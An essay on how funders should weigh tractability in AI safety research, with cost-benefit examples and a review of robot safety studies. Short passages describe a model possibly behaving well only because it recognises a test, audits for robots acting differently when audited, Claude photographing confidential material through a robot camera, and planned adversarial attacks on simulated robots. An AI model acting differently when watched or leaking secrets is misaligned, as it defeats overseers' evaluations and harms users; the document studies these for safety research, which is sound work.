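Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who used to aim at fully reverse-engineering neural networks, now defend working on tasks that give quick feedback. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which is supposed to represent a concept. It produced striking pictures and many papers, but when the team tried to use it to detect harmful requests, a much simpler method worked better. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that across the field, sparse autoencoders generally failed to beat simpler methods at useful work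 like detecting lies.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda's team proposes starting from a safety goal, choosing a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it, and judging methods by how well they perform on that task. Their main example comes from Lindsey's team at Anthropic, who wanted to know whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. They weakened the internal signals associated with that recognition and tested the model again. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda notes that a simple way of doing this worked better than more complex ones.

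Other defenders argue that researchers will have many chances to learn from failure. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, saying safeguards can evolve with the models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, says developers can fail at alignment many times and still be fine, since no single new model will gain a decisive advantage.

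The evidence supports part of each side's case. Adversarial examples fit Wentworth's description well, because thousands of people worked on a version of the problem that was easy to define. Sparse autoencoders partly fit it too. But quick feedback also let Nanda's team discover that sparse autoencoders weren't helping. Kutasov and colleagues compared many training sets, which would have been impossible without a quick test, and learned that explaining the reasons for good behaviour works better than only demonstrating it.

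Unlike the inventors of the failed defences, the blackmail researchers checked their work against something they hadn't been trying to improve. The inventors tested their defences against attacks that weren't designed to beat them. Choosing an easy problem seems to do less damage than checking the results poorly.

Soares's argument is harder to test, because it concerns systems much more capable than any that exist. *Teaching Claude Why* does not refute it, and Kutasov and colleagues themselves say that aligning superintelligent models is unsolved. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic similarly writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he thinks most current models are fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Poor generalisation in today's models is at least a mild version of what Soares predicts.

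Working directly on the central difficulty hasn't gone well either. MIRI tried this for years, but in January 2024 it announced that such research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that it would concentrate on policy and public communication. So the critics have given funders a good reason to doubt easy results, but they haven't offered a research programme with a better record.

Automated research makes those doubts more important. *Alignment sofort automatisiert*, an article in the German magazine *digital-magazin*, describes an Anthropic system that searches the literature, proposes a training method, tries it and keeps whatever works. It improved benchmark scores for all ten kinds of misbehaviour it worked on, without making the models less capable. If AI can raise almost any safety score cheaply, funders will learn very little from the fact that a research direction yields results.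 Experts in the 2025 survey already favoured work that produces measurements, but measurements that still predict harm after somebody has optimised for them may soon be scarce.

### Checks to ask for before funding

A funder can ask for an audit that the team doesn't use in development. Ideally, other people write it and the team sees only the final result. If the team tries 50 versions of a method and keeps the one with the best audit score, the audit has become part of the training. For a household robot, outsiders might write the dangerous instructions and test them in kitchens the team has never seen. They should run the same audit on a robot with the same underlying model but no safety method, to separate the method's effect from general improvement. They should also test whether the robot behaves differently when it has reason to suspect an audit.

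The team should also write down how its result would reduce harm, with a probability for each step. Suppose a new way of training robots to refuse dangerous instructions would prevent $50 million of harm if everything went well. The team gives a 60% chance that refusals in the audit carry over to homes, a 30% chance that manufacturers then adopt the method, and a 50% chance that attackers don't soon find a way round it. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, the expected benefit is

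$50 million × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = $4.5 million

The figures will be rough, but they show that talking to a manufacturer might be more useful than raising the benchmark score by another ten points.

The team should say in advance what result would end the project. It might agree to stop if the method raises its own test score by 20 points but its outside audit score by less than two. Nanda's team did something like this in March 2025, when it cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after they performed worse than simpler methods. Theoretical work needs a different condition. A team might stop if, after three years, its theory has predicted nothing about a real network that simpler theories don't. Steinhardt's warning about giving up after one failed version still applies, so the result should count against the whole approach. If the team can't think of such a result, the funder can't learn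 from the project that the money should go elsewhere.

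## Dividing effort between easier directions and harder problems

Some of the projects that pass these checks will be easy and others hard. Tractability helps a funder decide where to spend the next dollar. This is different from deciding how much a problem should receive in total, and a harder problem sometimes deserves a larger total.

### The next dollar and the total

Suppose two advisers agree that household robots do $1 billion of harm and that hiring a researcher costs $200,000. The optimist thinks each researcher would prevent $10 million of harm, so 100 researchers would solve the whole problem. The pessimist thinks each would prevent $1 million, so it would take 1,000.

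The optimist expects the next researcher to do $50 of good per dollar, and the pessimist expects only $5. Yet the pessimist wants a budget of $200 million, compared with the optimist's $20 million, because the pessimist expects the 101st researcher to be as useful as the first, while the optimist expects the first 100 to leave the 101st nothing to do.

This often causes confusion in career advice. Someone who hears that progress on climate change is slow may reply that the problem must need more people. Even if they're right, it doesn't follow that they should be one of those people. If work on another problem does $8 of good per dollar, even the pessimist should send the next researcher there, and come back to robots once the other problem's return falls below $5.

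Greater difficulty doesn't always justify a larger budget. If each researcher prevented only $100,000 of harm, the work would cost more than it saved and the right budget would be zero. The shape of the returns matters too. Suppose that returns are logarithmic, the problem does $1 billion of harm, and people have already spent $10 million on it. The next dollar then does this much good:

share solved per doubling × $1 billion / (0.69 × total spending)

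The table shows how far spending should rise if the funder stops when an extra dollar does only $1 of good.

| Share solved by each doubling | Good done by the next dollar | Total worth spending | Share solved by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $144 | $20 million | 100% |
| 20% | $29 | $289 million | 97% |
| 5% | $7 | $72 million | 14% |
| 1% | $1.44 | $14 million | 0.5% |

The next dollar does the most good on the easiest problem, but another $10 million would solve that problem completely. The largest budget goes to the problem where each doubling of funding solves another fifth of it. Additional spending on the hardest problem soon produces less value than it costs.

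For all-or-nothing problems, *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* argues that the less certain we are about how much work a problem needs, the less likely our own contribution is to decide the outcome. Suppose other people will put in 100 years of work. If the problem needs between 100 and 110 years, with every figure equally likely, one more year has a 10% chance of making the difference. If the range is instead 0 to 1,000 years, the chance is 0.1%. A funder who relies on a single best guess will therefore overrate the extra year if the guess is close to 100, and wrongly dismiss it as worthless if the guess is far from 100.

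### When to start the hard work

The usual case for doing easier work first is that researchers quickly find out whether they are on the right track. Newcomers can also learn on problems they have a chance of solving, and early results help raise money for later work.

The main reason to start hard work now is that it takes a long time. Suppose a programme needs eight years and would then prevent $50 million of harm a year. Starting three years late costs $150 million. Doing easier work in those three years makes up for the delay if it shortens the programme by more than three years, makes success much more likely, or prevents a similar amount of harm on its own. Several areas that experts in the 2025 survey rated important but hard, such as security engineering, probably need programmes of this length.

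Easy projects are also more likely to happen anyway. Suppose an easy project would prevent $5 million of harm a year, but another team would finish the same work a year later. Funding it now would prevent only one extra year of harm, or $5 million. A hard project that nobody else would try, with a 10% chance of preventing $50 million of harm a year for ten years, would prevent $50 million on average.

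A funder may still want to postpone some hard work until AI can do it more cheaply. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If that makes analysis and programming ten times cheaper, waiting until then to do them could be sensible. Building a laboratory or recruiting households for trials will take about as long in 2028 as it does now, so postponing that work would make less sense.

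### Paying to find out

A funder who can't tell whether a hard project is worthwhile can sometimes pay for a pilot. The pilot's value of information is how much its results would improve the funder's decision, on average.

Suppose a $10 million programme to develop sensors that stop a robot before it hits a child has a 30% chance of preventing $30 million of harm. The expected benefit is $9 million, so the funder should turn it down.

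Now suppose a $500,000 pilot would show for certain whether the programme will work. There is a 30% chance that the funder goes ahead and gains $20 million after paying for the programme, and a 70% chance that the funder stops there. On average, the pilot is worth

0.3 × $20 million − $0.5 million = $5.5 million

Real pilots make mistakes. Suppose this one has an 80% chance of an encouraging result if the programme would work, and a 20% chance if it wouldn't. The chance of an encouraging result is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%, and the chance of an encouraging result followed by a successful programme is 24%. The funder pays for the programme only after an encouraging result, so the average gain is

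0.24 × $30 million − 0.38 × $10 million − $0.5 million = $2.9 million

Even an unreliable pilot makes it worth starting on a programme that the funder should otherwise have refused.

A pilot is worth nothing if the funder would make the same decision whatever the result. If the sensors would prevent $200 million of harm, the programme would still have a 10% chance of success after a discouraging pilot, and that chance would be worth about $19 million. The funder should then skip the pilot and pay for the programme. Some of the hardest problems, such as controlling systems far more capable than people, have no cheap pilot.

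Some funders already pay for AI safety research in stages. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research on large groups of interacting AI agents, offers up to $300,000 for pilots and other exploratory work, and up to $1 million for more ambitious projects. One of the foundation's partners, Schmidt Sciences, funds longer projects a year at a time and bases renewal partly on progress. This lets it stop funding a project early, but a team that must report progress within 12 months may avoid problems that would take longer to show any.

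A call for proposals can also serve as a pilot. In its 2025 *Request for Proposals*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. It described the call as partly an experiment to measure demand for such funding.

### How funders apply the criterion

Funders that include tractability in a call for proposals often mean that the team is likely to complete its project. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* lists impact, tractability or feasibility, neglectedness, risk and cost-effectiveness. For tractability, the foundation considers whether the problem is tractable in general, whether the project is likely to succeed, and whether the team can carry it out. It judges impact assuming the project succeeds. For neglectedness, it asks how likely very similar work is to happen soon anyway.

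An assessor who put numbers on these criteria could combine them without the double counting that often affects informal uses of the ITN framework:

good per dollar = benefit if successful × chance of success × chance that nobody else would do it soon / cost

Suppose a $300,000 project would prevent $20 million of harm if it succeeded. If it has a 50% chance of success and a 60% chance that nobody else would do the work, it does $20 of expected good per dollar. But the figures have to refer to the same kind of success. If 50% is only the chance of producing a good paper, $20 million is probably too high an estimate of the harm that success would prevent.

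The Cooperative AI Foundation has also described tractability as whether a research area "lend[s] itself especially well to making progress". This definition is close to the useful-directions sense and has the same weaknesses.

The 2026 joint call replaces "tractability" with "feasibility and scope". Applicants need to show that their milestones are ambitious but achievable within the grant's one or two years. That is a reasonable condition for a grant, but it would exclude the early years of an eight-year programme unless those years had their own milestones.

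In its 2025 call for technical research, Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites, including tests of whether people can keep control of a misaligned model. It set a high bar for three others: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. It may have set the high bar for moonshots because it doubted that most proposals would work, or that its staff could recognise the good ones. It can't have thought the problem unimportant, because it also said there was an important possibility that no current approach would be enough for superintelligence.

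Open Philanthropy warned that its list of research directions leaned towards areas its grant evaluators knew and wasn't a ranking of the most important ones. One reader of *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI* welcomed the call but was sad to see so little emphasis on how to build an AI system that does what its developer intended. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* describes a separate call with criteria including the applicants' track record, cost-effectiveness and theory of change (how the work is supposed to lead to the result). Tractability wasn't a separate criterion, although theory of change largely overlaps with it.

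None of these criteria requires estimating what share of a problem the work would solve, and for a $300,000 project that share would usually be too small to estimate. But the funder has to consider it when choosing the topics for a call, because that choice rules out most of the alternatives before any proposals arrive.

### How the split depends on who decides

A funder that makes many grants can accept projects that will each probably fail. If it backs 20 projects with a 10% chance of success each, and their reasons for failing are unrelated, there is an 88% chance that at least one will succeed. But if all 20 depend on reading a robot's intentions from its internal signals, and nobody can do that, they will all fail.

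The funder should keep moving money towards whichever direction would do the most good with the next dollar, until the returns are about equal. It will usually fund both easy and hard work, because the returns to easy work fall as the best projects get funded.

A new researcher has only one project at a time and can't spread the risk. With the same 10% chance of success, the researcher will probably work for several years without succeeding. One compromise is to choose a hard problem whose early steps produce something useful, such as a dataset that other teams need. A researcher who expects other people to solve a problem within ten years has less reason to learn skills that are useful only for that problem.

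Funders can take on some of this risk by paying people for long enough to survive a failure. In its early-career track, the Cooperative AI Foundation also considers how much a grant would help a promising researcher's career, which can justify an easier project than the foundation would choose for its results alone.

Governments can pay for equipment that makes a field more tractable. Suppose a shared robot laboratory costs $10 million and cuts the cost of each safety project from $1 million to $300,000. It pays for itself after 15 projects, but no team with only one project would build it. In August 2026 the US National Science Foundation announced a similar programme for AI computing. According to Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*, it will fund up to ten regional hubs for researchers outside elite institutions, at $4 million to $12 million each over five years.

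### What AI labour changes

AI can now do some research tasks with little human effort, which makes some directions more tractable than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents finished research tasks on their own. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) points out that some of the increase may reflect changes in which tasks the researchers handed over.

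Success varied widely with the kind of work. Two figures in the table, for technical questions and for environments, come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article about the same study.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
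| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

How much time an agent saves also depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and an agent has a 46% chance of doing it correctly. If checking takes five minutes, the person can let the agent try, check the result, and redo the task if it is wrong. That takes 102 minutes on average instead of 180. If checking takes two hours, the average is 217 minutes, so working alone is faster. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

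Being able to check answers also helps developers train better models. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* explains that models can learn from their mistakes in math because answers are either right or wrong. In The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues more generally that the easier a result is to verify, the easier the task is to automate.

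In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 math papers by an unreleased model that had worked on about 4,000 open problems. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. They estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failed attempts cost the same, including them raises the cost to about $1,000 to $11,000 per result.

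A 9% success rate is good enough when finding the successes is cheap. The release included a complete computer-checked proof for 42% of the results. Suppose instead that an AI model proposed 4,000 ways to make household robots safer, 372 of them would work, and the only way to find out which was to test each one in a $100,000 trial. The trials would cost $400 million, or more than $1 million for each method that worked.

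Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research and write papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.

Ease of checking only partly explains OpenAI's figures. Engineers can test much of the code that runs finished models, yet agents did worst at writing it. A funder should therefore look for results on similar tasks before assuming AI will make a project cheaper.

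### Whether people should take the work that is harder to check

If AI gets much better at checkable work, the rest will take up a larger share of each project's time. Suppose a project needs six months of checkable work and six months of work that is hard to check. If AI makes the checkable part ten times faster, the project takes 6.6 months. Doubling the speed of the checkable part from there saves only about nine days, whereas doubling the speed of the hard-to-check part saves three months. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects this kind of bottleneck, and that its researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning.

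This is a good argument for moving experienced people towards choosing research directions and judging results, where OpenAI's staff still think they are better than AI. They value AI very highly for other work. Infobae reports that in one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. AI is strong competition for a newcomer whose main skill is writing experiment code.

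There is also good reason not to send everyone to work that is hard to check, since people get little feedback on it either. Reviewers could tell that the agents' papers were bad, but nobody can yet check whether a theory about superintelligent systems is right. Someone inexperienced could spend years on such a theory without learning whether they were any good at this kind of work.

The human advantage may not last. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first stage of building its models, credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long. It may therefore be a mistake for a student to spend five years training to do only what AI can't do now.

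People still have plenty of checkable work to do. Agents fail at more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks. They are also expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. Few university groups could pay that, so having a graduate student run an experiment may still be the cheapest option.

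Making hard work easier to check is a more promising job for many people. AI can't yet do this reliably, since agents succeeded only 29% of the time at building environments for training and testing models. In the robot example, a simulator that predicted injuries accurately enough to replace the $100,000 trials with $1,000 simulated ones would cut the cost of testing all 4,000 proposals from $400 million to $4 million. Researchers would still need some real trials to check the simulator's predictions.

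## Evidence that physical AI safety research makes progress

The Physical AI Safety Institute bases its claim of tractability on three kinds of method that researchers have carried over to robots from other fields: interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network), control theory and safety evaluation. It calls each an "existence proof", and the papers it cites support that description. Depending on what the researchers measured, an experiment can show that a method works on a robot model at all, that it improves some measurement, or that it reduces harm. Only a reduction in harm counts as progress in the ITN formula, although a good measurement can help predict one.

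### Steering a robot from the inside

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, took a technique for studying language models and applied it to VLAs. Häon and Stocking went on to launch the institute. The technique has four steps:

1. Each layer of a VLA contains thousands of neurons. When a neuron is active, it adds its own fixed list of numbers to the model's running calculation.
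2. The researchers translate each list into words by finding the tokens it makes more likely. One neuron's top tokens included "slow", "slowest" and "calm".
3. They group neurons with similar words into clusters, such as "slow" or "up".
4. While the robot works, they hold the neurons in one cluster at a chosen strength, whatever the cameras show.

The technique works on vision-language-action models because they keep much of what they learned from text. Training for robot control repurposed fewer than a quarter of their neurons. The technique also needs no extra robot data, which is expensive to collect.

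The team first tested it on OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, in ten long tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. With a "fast" cluster switched on, the robot's hand moved about 28% further on average than with a "slow" one. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, though some effects were tiny.

They then used a real UR5 arm running a smaller model, π0-FAST, which they trained on 75 recordings of the arm putting a toy penguin in a basket and 120 of it putting a toy seal on a plate. The arm's height or speed varied between recordings, but the instructions didn't mention this. Over ten runs each, switching on the "low" cluster of neurons produced the lowest paths, and switching on the "slow" cluster produced the smallest movements. Switching on random neurons made little difference, and adding words like "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than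 steering. With the "high" and "fast" clusters, the arm moved about the same as with the unmodified model.

The speed result is weaker than it looks, because the arm always carried out the unmodified model's commands in that test. The researchers only recorded what the steered model would have commanded at each step, so they didn't find out whether a steered arm would have moved slowly all the way to the plate.

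These experiments show that the direction exists and that steering can change a robot's height and the speed it tries to move at, but not that anything became safer. Häon and colleagues warn that a single cluster can mix up "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a cluster's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

### Correcting only when necessary

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, developed a method that adjusts the correction to the situation. They begin with an "observer", a formula that estimates something about the robot's behaviour from the model's internal state. Let x be the list of numbers that describes this state, averaged over all the model's tokens. The estimate is

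estimate = W · x + b

where the researchers work out W and b from labelled examples. A "controller" then checks whether the estimate is in the range they want. If it is below the minimum, m, the controller adds this to the state:

u = (m − estimate) × W / |W|²

This is the smallest change that raises the estimate to m. If the estimate is already in range, the controller does nothing.

Suppose the state has only two numbers and W is (3, 4). The observer estimates that the robot will lift a cup 5 cm, but the lift should be at least 20 cm. The controller adds 15 × (3, 4) / 25, which is (1.8, 2.4), to the state. That raises the estimate by 3 × 1.8 + 4 × 2.4 = 15 cm, to 20 cm.

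The controller guarantees the estimate, but it doesn't guarantee that the lift will succeed. To see what the robot would do, the team ran a model called π0.5 in 100 simulated trials with a wine bottle and in 50 trials of each of three tasks on a real arm. The table shows how often the robot did what the team wanted.

| Desired behaviour | Unmodified model | Better instructions | Häon and colleagues' method | Buurmeijer and colleagues' method |
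|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wine bottle by its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Hold a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The table is also a useful outside test of the earlier method, which helped on three tasks and made performance on the fourth much worse. The comparison isn't quite even, because Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted their observers to recordings of the unmodified model doing the same tasks, while the earlier method uses no such recordings.

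The measurement improved, and putting a fork in a blender is a recognisable hazard. But the team counted a trial as a success once the robot handled the right object, and didn't test whether it could finish the job. Fifty trials are also too few to rule out rare mistakes. A method that picked the fork 1% of the time would have a 61% chance of completing 50 trials without an error. In a million homes that each made one smoothie a day, it would pick the fork about 10,000 times a day. Buurmeijer and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee safety and suggest combining it with filters that check the robot's movements.

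For some purposes, a filter on the model's movement commands may be enough. When the team wanted the arm to lift objects no higher than 10 cm, or at least 20 cm, steering the model's internals worked much better than changing the instructions. But clipping the movement commands also worked well, and it requires no knowledge of the internals. Steering is more useful when a rule depends on what an object is, such as a rule against putting a fork in a blender, because limits on height or speed can't enforce it.

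### Memorised movements and small datasets

Both of those teams decided in advance which behaviours to look for. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features without choosing them beforehand. In the part of π0.5 that handles images and language, each autoencoder had 2,048 features and could use at most 100 of them to describe the model's activity at any moment.

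The team had thousands of features to sort, so they measured how each one behaved across the training recordings, including how many recordings it appeared in, how often it switched on and how long it stayed on. A feature that switches on briefly whenever the robot grasps something, in many different scenes, is general, while one that stays on through a few nearly identical recordings is probably memorised. They labelled a sample by hand and trained a simple classifier to label the rest.

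The large majority of features were memorised sequences from particular recordings. Some were general, and in LIBERO the team could use individual ones to steer the robot in ways that matched their apparent meaning, even across different tasks and scenes.

So sparse autoencoders work on robot models, but there is less for them to find than a safety researcher would like. The memorised features may help explain why VLAs are brittle. Swann and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' success rates on LIBERO tasks fell from more than 90% to nearly zero when researchers systematically changed the scenes. A robot that has memorised a movement may have no general concept of "hot" or "fragile" for researchers to detect or strengthen.

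The institute expected something like this, warning that sparse autoencoders may have limited success on VLAs because the open robot datasets are small and narrow. Swann and colleagues found that fine-tuning on small datasets made memorisation worse, whereas training on DROID, a larger and more varied dataset, produced more general features. Robot companies are already paying for thousands of hours of new recordings, so this obstacle may shrink without any safety funding, at least for researchers who can access the companies' models.

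### Knowing something without acting on it

More data may not remove another obstacle. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang ran three robot models through more than 25,000 trials and found that visual input influenced the models far more than instructions did. In an expanded version (2026), they could read the link between words and objects from the models' internal activity with over 99% accuracy. They conclude that the fault arises later, when the models turn this information into movement.

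This matters for making robots safer by monitoring their internal signals. A monitor might correctly detect that a robot has recognised a child in its path, and the arm might still swing towards the child. A chatbot can also fail to act on what it has recognised, but VLAs often have a separate component for actions, and most interpretability work has so far focused on the part inherited from language models. Buurmeijer and colleagues, for instance, left the action component out of their analysis, though Swann and colleagues trained autoencoders on it.

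*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points to another finding by Grant's team, that averaging a model's internal activity over its tokens destroys information the model needs to act. Buurmeijer and colleagues' observers rely on this kind of average. Their results can still hold, because the controller uses the average only to decide on a correction and otherwise leaves each token's information in place. But an observer may be unable to detect some hazards from an average, such as one finger under a descending cup.

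Two new studies from 2026 support the institute's claim that researchers can readily find useful directions, though neither is about injuries. In June, *Beyond Task Success* compared the behaviour and internal representations of VLAs with those of world action models, another kind of RFM. The October study of instructions traces how π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 respond to changes in wording, including inside their action components.

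### Stopping before failure becomes unavoidable

The institute's example from control theory is closer to preventing harm because the researchers counted failures that people would care about. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), the failure was spilling a bag of sweets.

Reachability analysis works out which situations a robot can still rescue. If someone yanks an open bag upwards by its closed end, there is a moment when nothing has spilled but no movement can prevent a spill. A robot that waits for the first sweet to fall will react too late. Let s be the present situation, a an action and f(s, a) the situation that follows. Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin that is negative if the failure has already happened. The value of a situation is

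V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

In words, a situation is only as safe as the worst moment still to come, assuming the robot always takes the best available action. Suppose the bag is still full, so ℓ(s) is 0.5, but even the best next movement leads to a situation with a value of −0.2. Then V(s) is −0.2 and the spill is already unavoidable.

Engineers have used this for years to prevent collisions, where they can write down the positions and the laws of motion. Nobody can easily write equations for a soft bag full of sweets, so Nakamura and colleagues learned them from camera images:

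1. They recorded 1,300 short runs with a robot arm and a bag of Skittles. In 1,000 the arm moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag safely, and in 150 it picked up the bag and spilled some.
2. From these they trained a world model, which predicts how a compressed version of the camera images will change after each movement.
3. They labelled the images that showed a spill and trained a classifier to provide ℓ.
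4. They calculated V, along with a policy for avoiding spills, entirely inside the world model's predictions, so this step caused no further spills.
5. Fifteen times a second, the finished filter predicts what the next command will do. If the predicted value is too low, the spill-avoiding policy takes over.

The team checked the method on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, where they could calculate the right answer exactly. From 250 starting points where escape was possible, the filter kept the car safe 96% of the time, using only images and the car's heading. A version given the car's exact position kept it safe 98.4% of the time.

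In a harder simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The filter cut the share of trials with a fallen block from 36% to 20%, and the robot completed the task in all the others. A rival method reduced this share to 22%, but only with a setting so cautious that the robot failed to finish the task in 70% of trials.

For the main test on the real arm, the researchers deliberately trained a bad policy to lift the bag by the closed end, using bags they had secretly sealed, and then gave it open ones. The policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The spills with the filter were also much smaller, and three of the four involved a single Skittle. The filter didn't hinder a well-trained policy,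 which dropped one Skittle in 15 trials with or without it.

A measurement improved, and spilled sweets are themselves a small harm. A funder could reasonably think that a filter like this would also reduce spills of hot coffee and so prevent injuries, but this is far from certain. A kitchen contains far more variety than a shelf of sweets, and the filter didn't work on every kind of sweet the team tested. It worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but failed with two kinds of M&M's, probably because those bags are stiffer and move differently.

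A filter can also avoid only the failures its world model can predict, so someone has to provide examples of them. When the researchers trained the simulated car on data without any right turns, the filter classified situations as hopeless if a right turn was the only way out. Researchers can easily spill sweets 150 times to provide examples, but for serious injuries, such as a child being scalded, they would need dummies, simulations or some way to generalise from milder accidents. Nakamura and colleagues say that their version has no formal guarantee, although the theory behind it can provide one when the equations are exact.

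### Asking a model what is dangerous

The third kind of transfer is a way of testing judgement. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces the ASIMOV benchmark, built at Google DeepMind, in which AI models judge whether an instruction to a robot is undesirable. "Semantic safety" here means common-sense rules that depend on what things are, such as not serving peanuts to someone allergic to them.

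Robots can't safely act out thousands of accidents, so the team generated most of the questions with AI. They used a model to suggest dangerous changes to ordinary pictures of homes and offices, like adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator made each change, and the first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene. Other questions came from about 338,000 injury reports that American hospitals filed in 2023. One of these questions describes a man slicing carrots on a mandoline and asks whether he should forget to use the guard.

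The team used the same process to generate rules, which they combined into "constitutions" for a robot to follow. To improve a rule, they had a language model describe a case where it would go wrong, amend it to cover that case, and repeat. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being would forbid surgery, so an amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

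With the best generated constitution, a model agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than with a human-written constitution or none. Amending one constitution raised its score from 68.7% to 80.6%. This is clear progress on a measure of how models answer questions, but a model could correctly say that a pan is too hot to hand to a child and still misjudge where the child is standing.

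About one judgement in six is still wrong. Some of these errors will be on cases where people disagree. Sermanet and colleagues had human labels for 1,140 of the benchmark's 2.9 million instructions. They acknowledge that a model can answer many of the automatically generated picture questions without the picture, and they wrote a smaller set by hand that requires it, with instructions like "Place finger under this".

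Some constitutions also led the model to reject all the known attacks it was tested on, which targeted robots controlled by language models. That is encouraging, but many of the failed defences against adversarial examples also withstood known attacks. Sermanet and colleagues describe a separate "safety brain" that would check every instruction before a robot obeyed it, but they haven't built one.

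### When the rules stay behind

A model's behavior in conversation doesn't reliably predict what it will do with a robot. The institute's example comes from *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), which tested language models as planners for a robot, without the VLA that would normally control its movements. According to the institute, Claude used the robot's camera to photograph confidential material and gave the picture to the user, although the same model refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text.

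The institute concludes that Claude's restriction was shallow, tied to the form of the request and not to the act of revealing a secret. Claude may instead have failed to understand what it was photographing. Sharrock and colleagues found that social understanding was one of the models' greatest weaknesses, along with planning movements in several steps. The best models scored 40% on the whole benchmark, while people averaged 95%. The two explanations call for different remedies, since a more capable model would fix a misunderstanding but, if the restriction is shallow, might photograph secrets more efficiently.

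Models that developers had fine-tuned for reasoning about physical settings scored no better than the others. The models were all from 2025, so the scores are probably out of date, but the results still show that developers need to test safety training again once a model controls a robot. The institute says this is expensive, because robot tests take much more labour than text tests and safety training needs a wide range of examples.

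The argument from transfer may hold only in part, because the tools for studying and correcting models carry over to robots with some work, but the good behaviour that developers have trained into a model may not.

The institute hopes to speed up this work through a workshop on the science of physical AI safety at the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning. It invited papers and demonstrations on interpreting, aligning and controlling RFMs, with submissions opening on 12 August. Good submissions would be further evidence that useful directions exist. The institute also plans workshops with set challenges, including one that would study harm more directly. Teams would look for the smallest change to an instruction or camera image that makes a simulated robot collide with something, use too much force or misunderstand its task. The organisers would score how severe the result was.

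### What a fall in harm looks like

Older kinds of robot safety show what stronger evidence would involve. In factories, the main danger is that a machine will hit or crush someone, so engineers can define safety in physical units. In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It sets limits on force and pressure for 29 areas of the body, and an engineer can drive a robot against a sensor to see whether it stays within those limits.

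This is a better measurement than most of those in the RFM studies because it relates directly to pain and injury. Meeting the standard still doesn't prove that injuries fell, which would take accident records from before and after factories adopted it. The standard also leaves out most of the institute's concerns. An arm can stay within every force limit while putting a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to a guest who is allergic to them.

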